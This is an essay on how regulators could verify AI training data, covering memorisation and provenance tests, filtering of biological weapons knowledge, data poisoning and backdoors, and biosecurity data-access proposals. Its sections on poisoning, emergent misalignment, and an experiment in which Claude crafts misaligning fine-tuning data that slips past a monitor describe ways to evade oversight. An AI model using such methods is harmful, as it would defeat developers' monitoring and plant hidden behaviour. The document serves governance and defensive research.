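Models sometimes reproduce their training texts. If a short prompt produces a long, distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence that the model was trained on the passage. Authors and publishers have brought this kind of evidence to court.

The best-known result on books comes from *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), which measured how likely models with published weights were to continue passages from books word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the 405B model, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it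 could generate nearly all the rest. Memorisation on that scale is unlikely to come from quotations found online, although these might account for a famous paragraph.

Those books are exceptionally popular and probably appeared in the training data many times. Hayes and colleagues took a model that saw its data once and tried to extract the texts that their membership test had correctly flagged. Even the easiest text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An obscure document on how to make a pathogen more transmissible would probably be closer to these texts than to Harry Potter in how hard it is to extract.

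### Whether one model descends from another

A developer can also get the effects of training data by starting from someone else's model. If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, its declared dataset may be accurate and still omit most of the data that shaped the weights. The training records that Liu and Sharma designed do not close this gap.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models directly. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change the output. Units in the same position therefore correspond if one model descends from the other, but not if the two began from separate random weights. The test checks whether the models are more alike in their actual order than after random shuffles. For independent models, the actual order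 is equivalent to another random shuffle, so the false positive rate is exact. Among 210 pairs of published models, the test correctly identified every related pair.

A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches up units that behave alike before comparing the models. It still works if the units are shuffled or the architecture is changed in some ways, but it does not have an exact false positive rate. Neither test is designed to detect a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs.

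If the suspect model's weights are secret, the original developer can use the order of its own training data to test whether the suspect model was derived from its model. Models memorize recent examples best, an effect Choi and colleagues measured between checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suspect model gave higher probabilities to texts that came later in the original model's training. Because the developer had shuffled those texts at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of the pattern arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

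### Why a negative result proves little

Failing to detect a document in a model is much weaker evidence than detecting it. Suppose a verifier puts the probability that a document was in the training data at 50%, then applies the best single-document test from the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. A positive result raises the probability to 90%, but a negative result lowers it only to 48%, because the test misses more than nine in ten of the documents that were used.

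Testing for a collection of documents is more informative than testing for a single document. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting the collection and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the model was trained on it from 50% to 17%. These figures assume a reference model almost identical to the one under investigation, and a developer that did not rewrite the documents. Rossi and colleagues treat a negative result from their test as inconclusive. A marker that goes undetected may have been in the training data but too short or too rare for the model to learn, and most training texts cannot be extracted from any model.

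To confirm that a developer has not used banned training data, a verifier needs records made during training. The finished model can at best expose a false record. If it recognises a marker from a document that its training record omits, either the record is incomplete or the text reached the model by another route, and the developer has to explain which.

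## Whether a dataset's contents reveal dangerous capabilities

Training records, cryptographic proofs and membership tests help establish which data a developer used, but regulators usually want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. They can learn that from a list of training data only if leaving out dangerous material also leaves out the dangerous ability, and if an inspector could find such material in a dataset that contained it. So far, results from small models are fairly encouraging on whether removing the material prevents the ability, but discouraging on whether inspectors could find it.

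### Removing knowledge from the data

Researchers test the effect of removing data by training models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. *Deep Ignorance*, by a team from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough such experiment on language models. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and filtered out text about biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on such topics and treated any document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. Their stricter filter deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of a smaller one used in the last stage of training. A milder version passed the suspect documents in the smaller dataset to a classifier, which kept almost half of them.

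The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need. A model could beat chance without this knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

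Filtering would achieve little for a model with published weights if users could easily restore the knowledge. Most safeguards for such models suppress knowledge after training, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on the relevant text usually undo them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading older method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

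The cost of fine-tuning is a low barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of this length costs less than $100. Finding the right text may be harder. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the test questions and the documents behind them cost more than $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

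Anthropic measured a smaller effect when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a classifier scored every document, and the developers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment could not have shown a large effect. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

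A classifier's good score on a test set doesn't establish that a filter using it works. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best one scored 0.96 on documents that a language model had written for the test. But when they used it to double-check the flags of a classifier that takes less compute to run, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Certifying a filter therefore requires training a model on the filtered data and measuring what it knows.

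Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering training data changes as models grow. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology, because small models have too little knowledge of weapons to measure usefully. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared a filter that deleted whole documents with one that deleted only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, deleting whole documents left a model that predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Deleting only words and phrases reduced that fraction to one seven-thousandth. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models with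 up to 5 billion parameters.

The results on fine-tuning are less consistent. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after phrase-level filtering as after "unlearning", a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document-level filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance*, which also deleted whole documents, reported a more than tenfold advantage over older safeguards. The two experiments used different filters, topics, model sizes and comparison methods, so a regulator should not treat any of these figures as typical.

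Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. Nobody has published a test large enough to settle this. The largest model of publicly known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is almost 60 times larger.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

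Filtering has gone furthest in models trained on biological sequences. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids much as a text model learns from words, and scientists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The training data for ESM3-open, one such model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

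Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of removing viral data by training protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without it. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and close relatives, 4.8% of all entries. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences at every size, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Filtering clearly worsened predictions of the effects of viral mutations only in the two largest models. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other mutations.

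These averages combine very different results for different viral families. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions, partly because the models would have had little ability to predict those mutations even without filtering. The tests also measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how much a change in those scores changes the risk of an attack.

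Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12–20 hours on a single H100 and cost $47–79. It used less than 0.5% of the original training compute, by the usual formula. Fine-tuning the next smaller model, with 650 million parameters, would have cost about $15. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the cost of finding the sequences, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant data is public.

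One result supports rules on training data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models generally lost skill on those families and kept it on the rest, so they had not learned the missing families from related ones. An inventory of training sequences is therefore a good guide to what this kind of model can do until someone trains it further, and controlling access to the sequences would make further training harder.

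### Abilities that filtering leaves behind

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it when a document or search tool supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each given with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. *Deep Ignorance* notes that people able to search for the papers could read them themselves, which limits the extra danger. This is less reassuring when the model can find, combine and explain papers that its user would not understand.

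Models can also recover part of what a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained without viral proteins on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one remained behind, but it had become considerably more useful for viruses without training on any viral proteins. Gupta and colleagues raise a similar concern, that models can combine harmless facts into something harmful. A frontier model that can search the web and reason at length has more ways to fill gaps than the small models in these experiments, so the experiments may overstate how much capability filtering would remove from it.

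None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to hack, and it is hard to see what data a developer would delete to do so. A filter could recognise a manual for a particular attack, but finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding of software as fixing one, and a model gets that understanding from ordinary code. Removing enough code to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model's ability to program. An inspector who finds a trillion tokens of code in a dataset can tell that the model may be good at hacking, but that is true of any other frontier model.

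Filtering also works poorly when it targets behaviour rather than knowledge. Maini et al. and Li et al. each trained models on data without toxic or harmful text, then gave them safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* offers a plausible explanation. A precise fact, such as a step in a laboratory procedure, appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them cannot guess it. But a model needs no special information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may have to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering limits harmful capabilities better when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour.

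A surprising result in *Deep Ignorance* should make inspectors cautious about judging data by reading it. Adding documents with deliberately false information about biological threats was meant to make the model even less capable, but it brought no clear benefit and often raised the model's test scores. The paper suggests that text that merely sounded like biology may have helped the model guess answers.

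### Searching for a few bad documents

A body of specialised knowledge takes up a noticeable share of a dataset, but a deliberate attack may not. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the training data to change how the model behaves, often by planting a backdoor that a certain trigger activates. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

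In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model barely changed as the model and its dataset grew. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

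Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents to teach. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. They did not check whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Still, the result means we cannot assume that a tiny share of bad data will have a tiny effect.

An inspector would find it almost impossible to locate 250 documents by sampling. In a collection of 10 billion, by the sampling rule, the inspector would have to draw about 120 million documents at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250, and would still have to recognise it.

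Scanning the whole dataset is more realistic. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. If the computing time grows in proportion to the text, a similar scan of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 82,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the chip-hours Meta used for pre-training.

A full scan would produce many false alarms. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless documents would flag 10 million of them in a collection of 10 billion. If it also catches 90% of the 250 harmful documents, about one flag in 44,000 would be correct. The table shows how long people would need to check the flags, assuming one minute per document and 2,000 working hours per person per year.

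| Innocent documents wrongly flagged | Number in 10 billion | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 830 person-years |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 83 person-years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 person-months |
| 1 in 40 million | 250 | about 4 hours |

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to catch all 250 bad documents and wrongly flag only one in every 40 million harmless ones. A second classifier could check the first one's flags, but two classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult texts, and Chen and colleagues found that a second check made their filter worse.

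False alarms matter much less to a developer who only wants to remove dangerous text. Deleting 10 million documents shrinks the collection by 0.1%, and *Deep Ignorance* deleted more than 8% without noticeable harm to other abilities. An imperfect filter can also stop an attack. If a filter had removed 150 of the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the remaining 100 would have been too few, although an attacker could respond by planting more. Regulators would therefore do better to require an over-cautious filter and verify that the developer ran it than to send inspectors to look for individual documents. The verifier could run the same filter over the declared dataset and check whether it removes anything.

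To do this, the verifier would need to know what the filter was, and developers rarely publish that. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered the data for a model with published weights, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It also quotes Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, who calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Deep Ignorance* found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it measured success. Filtering described as being for safety may not target dangerous capabilities. In a section on filtering training data for safety, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

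Over-cautious filters work for topics that a program can recognise, but a text's topic does not always predict its effect on a model. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while their aim is to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine. They note that GPT-2 learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. A classifier that labelled whole pages would have marked these as English and let them through.

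### Data that passes screening

Someone who knows how the screening works can write data to get past it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Claude to produce fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

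Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made their test favour the attacker. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and a real attacker would probably not have the monitor to practise on. But verification could give a dishonest developer that chance to practise. The classifier in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme, for example, is public. Keeping it secret until the developer has committed to the dataset would reduce this risk, but an honest developer could not then check its data in advance.

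A model can also become misaligned without anyone intending it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists earlier studies that produced this effect even with harmless or unrelated data. An inspector who read such data would have no reason to reject it.

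Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of poisoned data can also depend on the clean data around it. They fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had little effect on their own, then mixed in similar clean examples. One test used a harmless trait, answering in German. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German, but with 100,000 clean examples added, it did so 72% of the time when a certain cue was present, and never without the cue. This was possible even though no training example contained any German, because traits can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated outputs.

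The effect was smaller for misalignment. In one experiment, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions, only slightly more than the original model's 4.3%. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%, but only under instructions like those that had accompanied the poisoned examples. Under normal instructions, it stayed at about the original level. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model learn when the bad behaviour applies.

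Clarke and colleagues tested only an image classifier and two small language models, and they did not study pre-training. If the effect also occurs in larger models, a verifier would have to assess the full training mixture and could not clear it one supplier or one file at a time. Two collections could each pass every test, including a trial that trains a model on each one separately, and still produce a backdoor when combined.

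Other researchers have had some success in finding the responsible examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents a method that predicts from the training data whether fine-tuning will misalign a model and picks out the rows likely to be responsible. The researchers tried it on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On all four models tested, removing the rows it picked led to the smallest increase in misalignment, though an ordinary classifier did equally well on one of them.

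*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each harmful example contributed to emergent misalignment. Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the misalignment. The estimates carried over from one model family to another, but they worked best on the model that had produced them. A verifier with both the dataset and the developer's model could therefore learn more than a verifier with only the dataset.

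### Which dangers composition predicts

A dataset's contents are most informative about abilities that depend on a recognisable body of specialised text, such as detailed knowledge of particular pathogens. If a verifier has established that a model was not trained on such text, the model probably cannot supply that knowledge without outside sources. This is useful evidence about a model that its developer keeps on its own servers and offers without search tools. It is weaker evidence about a model with published weights, because others can fine-tune it on the missing text at little cost.

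Inferring dangerous capabilities from the presence of dangerous data is less reliable. A model may have trained on dangerous text without learning much from it, as the low scores of Anthropic's unfiltered model suggest. The developer may also have removed the knowledge after training. Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. It has shown that training can instead confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights. A developer could then give trusted scientists the full model and everyone else a reduced one. Both versions would have the same training data, so an inspector would have to test each one to tell them apart.

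Tests of the finished model can strengthen the evidence from its dataset, even for narrow knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, among others, argues that if a model still lacks an ability after determined attempts to bring it out, including fine-tuning, then it probably never had it. Such tests do not depend on the developer's account of its data. Hacking, long-term planning and deception draw on general skill, so most of the evidence about them has to come from testing, and testers should give the model the tools and thinking time that its users will have.

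Backdoors are hard to detect, whether by inspecting the training data or by testing the model. The harmful documents may be too few to find and too ordinary to recognise, and a tester who does not know the trigger will see a model that behaves normally. In the German experiment, a tester who never used the right cue would have found nothing. A record of who supplied each part of the data, and who could have altered it, may be more useful against backdoors than a description of what the data contains.

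## Restricting dangerous data at its source

Inspecting a dataset after training can at best reveal that a developer used dangerous data. A government could act earlier by making such data hard to get. Whether this works depends on how many people already have the data and whether developers have to go through an intermediary to get it.

### The data supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues map the route that data takes to a frontier model and propose rules for most of the parties along it.

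| Party | Examples | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | People who post online, researchers, businesses | Hide registered markers in dangerous documents so that developers can find and exclude them |
| Aggregators | Common Crawl, Google | Record where each scraped page came from |
| Vendors | Scale AI, Surge AI, Getty Images | Check who the customers are and report datasets |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, university laboratories | Report datasets, filter them and protect them from theft |

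Data producers are too numerous to regulate individually, and most never deal with a developer directly. Vendors are easier to regulate because they have contracts and bank accounts. Some vendors also hire specialists to write custom training material, so those vendors would notice if a customer asked for thousands of worked problems in virology.

### Customer checks, reports and security

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that data vendors verify their customers' identities, as banks must do to make money laundering harder. A vendor would collect a buyer's details, confirm them through an independent source, keep a record of the sale, and tell the government who had requested certain datasets. These rules would apply to large purchases and to sensitive kinds of data. A size threshold alone would miss small but dangerous datasets. For example, the biology text used for fine-tuning in *Deep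 Ignorance* was about 0.002% as large as Llama 3.1 405B's training data.

Vendors could adjust the checks to the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, takes this approach to software. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the framework has four risk levels. Anyone could use a simple predictor of protein interactions, but a user of a model trained on dangerous pathogen genomes would have to document the project and work under their institution's oversight.

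A sales record shows who bought a dataset, but not whether they trained a model on it. It is still useful because it comes from someone other than the developer. A verifier could compare vendors' records with the developer's declaration, much as a tax office compares what employers and employees report, and ask about any purchase the developer left out. This fails if the vendor and the developer collude. A developer could also evade the check by directly hiring the specialists who make the data, buying through a front company or using a foreign supplier. Vendors also cannot stop buyers from passing on copies of the data.

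Hausenloy and colleagues would also make vendors and large developers disclose their pre-training and post-training datasets to an outside auditor. The reports would cover each dataset's size, sources, contents and filtering. An auditor would learn much more from them than from sales records, but would need other evidence that they were true. The auditor would also need the staff to assess trillions of tokens, and a central store of every developer's data would attract thieves. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting only hashes and leaving the datasets with the developers until it had a reason to inspect the data.

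*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less demanding option. Developers would register each frontier model with their national government before deploying it, and state the amount, type and provenance of its training data. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that broke the rules would pay a percentage of their turnover, and businesses that used frontier models would have to check that the models were registered. The registry could help an investigation, but it would not keep dangerous data out of a model, because developers would not need a licence and could register after training was over.

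Better security protects datasets from outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues want developers and vendors to guard training data, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as model weights, with encryption, access limits and audits. Companies already have a commercial reason to do this, because a rival that stole the data could build a similar model. But security doesn't help a verifier find out what a developer does with its own data, and users can sometimes extract passages of that data from the finished model.

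Hausenloy and colleagues would start with hidden markers, then add reports and customer checks, and finally require filtering and security if necessary. This phased approach would keep costs down for ordinary data. For the most dangerous data, however, security should come first, because later rules cannot undo a leak.

### Why files are harder to withhold than chips

A leak can undermine controls on data more than controls on chips, because a single leak can give everyone the whole dataset. In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Such controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. Smugglers who divert 1% of the chips gain about 1% of the computing power, and the supplier can still refuse the next order.

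It is safer to keep one copy of a dangerous dataset and have approved researchers come to use it than to send each of them a copy, because every additional copy can leak. If 50 laboratories each hold a copy and each has, for illustration, a 1% chance of leaking it in any given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, in the first year and 92% over five years.

Controls also do little about data that is already public. Scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and later reconstructed the virus. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) calls this a landmark case of the risks of open genomic data. A new rule would not remove copies people already have. Restriction therefore works best for data that is new, expensive to produce and not yet public. NTI recommends managing access to the very large biological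 datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years.

### Grading pathogen data by risk

In biology, functional data links changes in a virus's genes to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, considers this data a useful choke point because producing it takes laboratory work and expertise.

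*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which Pannu co-authored, is the most developed proposal for controlling such data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None |
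| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
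| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Advance screening |

Researchers would work with data in the top two levels inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they send their code instead of downloading the data. It has no incoming internet connection, and staff check results before releasing them. If someone trained a model on highly hazardous data there, the raw weights would stay inside too, since releasing them could spread the capability the controls were meant to contain. The system's logs would also give a verifier a record, independent of the developer, of who had used the data and for what.

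Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would cover only newly created data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to companies as well as to researchers with government grants, unlike much existing US biosafety policy.

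The definitions of the levels need more work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise current research rules for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce, yet their own levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They expect the board to replace this wording with specific viral families, data types and quantities.

The levels also assume that models need functional data to learn the most dangerous skills, which is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models could learn enough from sequences, most of the relevant data would already be public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's performance on viruses using only public sequences and less than $80 of computing. Controls on new BDL-1 data would therefore achieve little,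 and the case for the system depends mostly on its upper levels.

Pannu guesses that 99% of biological data would stay open, and that the upper levels, BDL-3 and BDL-4, would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer, though nobody keeps a full count. Most high-level data comes from the United States, according to a discussion published by Lawfare. A US rule could therefore cover much of it at first, but Bloomfield and colleagues think the system can last only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

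The levels remain a proposal, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes them as one. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general call for data controls, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported as an endorsement of the framework itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, builds on that earlier call.

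### Lessons from human genetic data

Scientists already accept privacy controls on human genetic data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) compares two systems run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The older one, dbGaP, stores data from many studies. A committee of federal employees reviews every request, including repeat requests from the same scientist. Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions can take months and that some seem arbitrary to applicants, who find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

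The other system, the All of Us Research Program, approves people instead of individual requests. A user's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility, and the user takes courses, passes an exam, agrees to a code of conduct and publishes a description of each study. Users analyse the data on the programme's own computers and cannot take individual records away. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed, which suggests that many will accept strict conditions to get valuable data. The number of signatories does not measure how often users break the rules.

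The All of Us research programme is a less reassuring precedent for AI, because researchers can build a model inside the system but cannot take it out, and they may not use the data to train outside models. The National Academies therefore doubt that it is a suitable template for biological training data in general, although it shows that an operator can keep the data, the model and its users in one controlled place. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such environments are expensive, that large training runs may need special computing clusters, and that existing environments have not been shown to support training on that scale. They want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

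### The cost to open science

The National Academies object that nobody can tell in advance which data points make a model dangerous. The same data may help a model predict both whether a virus will become more virulent and whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine will be harmless. Developers would have to leave out large amounts of data to prevent the dangerous predictions, and would lose useful predictions too. The National Academies consider broad restrictions impractical and likely to hinder research. They recommend that US agencies fund more public datasets for training biological AI.

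Bloomfield and colleagues reply that they would restrict only a narrow set of data and still let qualified scientists use it. A vaccine developer, for example, could train a model on BDL-4 data in a secure environment. This answers much of the objection for approved researchers, but not for those who want to publish a model trained on such data. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling the data would make it safer to publish other models, because people would find it harder to get the data needed to add the skills those models lack. A report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposes a similar compromise, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, favours large projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the data most open to misuse.

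Data restrictions are harder to manage during outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that in January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, so an expert panel might have hesitated to lift them while vaccine designers waited. The exception would also have come too late for some of the most useful data. Pannu recalls that designers knew to target the virus's spike protein because of research years earlier on the related SARS virus, and the proposal might have restricted some of that research. A workable system would need to release data automatically at the first sign of an outbreak and approve vaccine researchers for access well beforehand.

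Restrictions also conflict with how universities reward scientists. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees give credit for openly published software and models but would rarely value a controlled release. However, *Methods for safely sharing dual-use genetic data* (2026) notes that some scientists already hesitate to share pathogen genomes because others might misuse them. A trusted repository might persuade them to share more.

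### A lower compute threshold for biological models

Governments can also use the type of data to decide which models to monitor, without restricting the data itself. Executive Order 14110, for example, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. 100 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform that many operations in about 29 days, so the order covered projects far too small to stand out in a search for large data centres. Applying such a low threshold to every kind of model would have covered many harmless ones.

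The genome model Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), and predicted them one at a time. By the usual formula for training compute, any model trained on that much data would pass the threshold of 10^23 operations if it had more than about 1.9 billion parameters.

The word "mainly" left a large gap. A developer could have trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens plus all 9 trillion of Evo 2's without having to report it. Biological sequences would have made up only 37% of the data, so the general threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied, and the run would have used about 6 × 10^25.

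The rule also treated all biological sequences alike. It would have covered a large model trained on plant genomes, but not a small one trained on dangerous viral data. Counted on its own, the fine-tuning by Maiwald and colleagues would have fallen outside the rule, because at 40% utilisation it used less than 1/3,000 of the threshold compute. A regulator would also have needed to check the data to know which threshold applied.

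President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds that Congress has passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI in biology, and that companies have partly filled the gap with their own standards. The White House has since launched the Genesis Mission, which Axios describes as an effort to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. If agencies pool their biological data for such projects, they will have to agree on who may use it. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes replacing agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered framework.

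## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Controls on data at its source depend on developers getting their data from somebody else, but developers increasingly have models write it. This synthetic data needs no vendor and leaves no sales record, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that developers could generate and use it covertly. This is the main weakness of data oversight, and it takes several forms. A model can rewrite a document so that the knowledge remains but its source is no longer visible. A developer can distil a rival's model by training on its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data during the run, so the developer has no dataset to declare in advance.

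Frontier developers rarely publish how much they use synthetic data, distillation or reinforcement learning. Hausenloy and colleagues' view that synthetic data was not yet a viable alternative to human data is out of date. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by a member of the Olmo 3 team, calls synthetic data "arguably the single most useful method" for improving models day to day. The team used millions of chip-hours to generate it, compared with about one million, on different chips, to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of compute, as Olmo 3's extended run showed. How much developers rely on rivals' outputs is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from companies and governments that want to stop the practice.

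### Knowledge without its source

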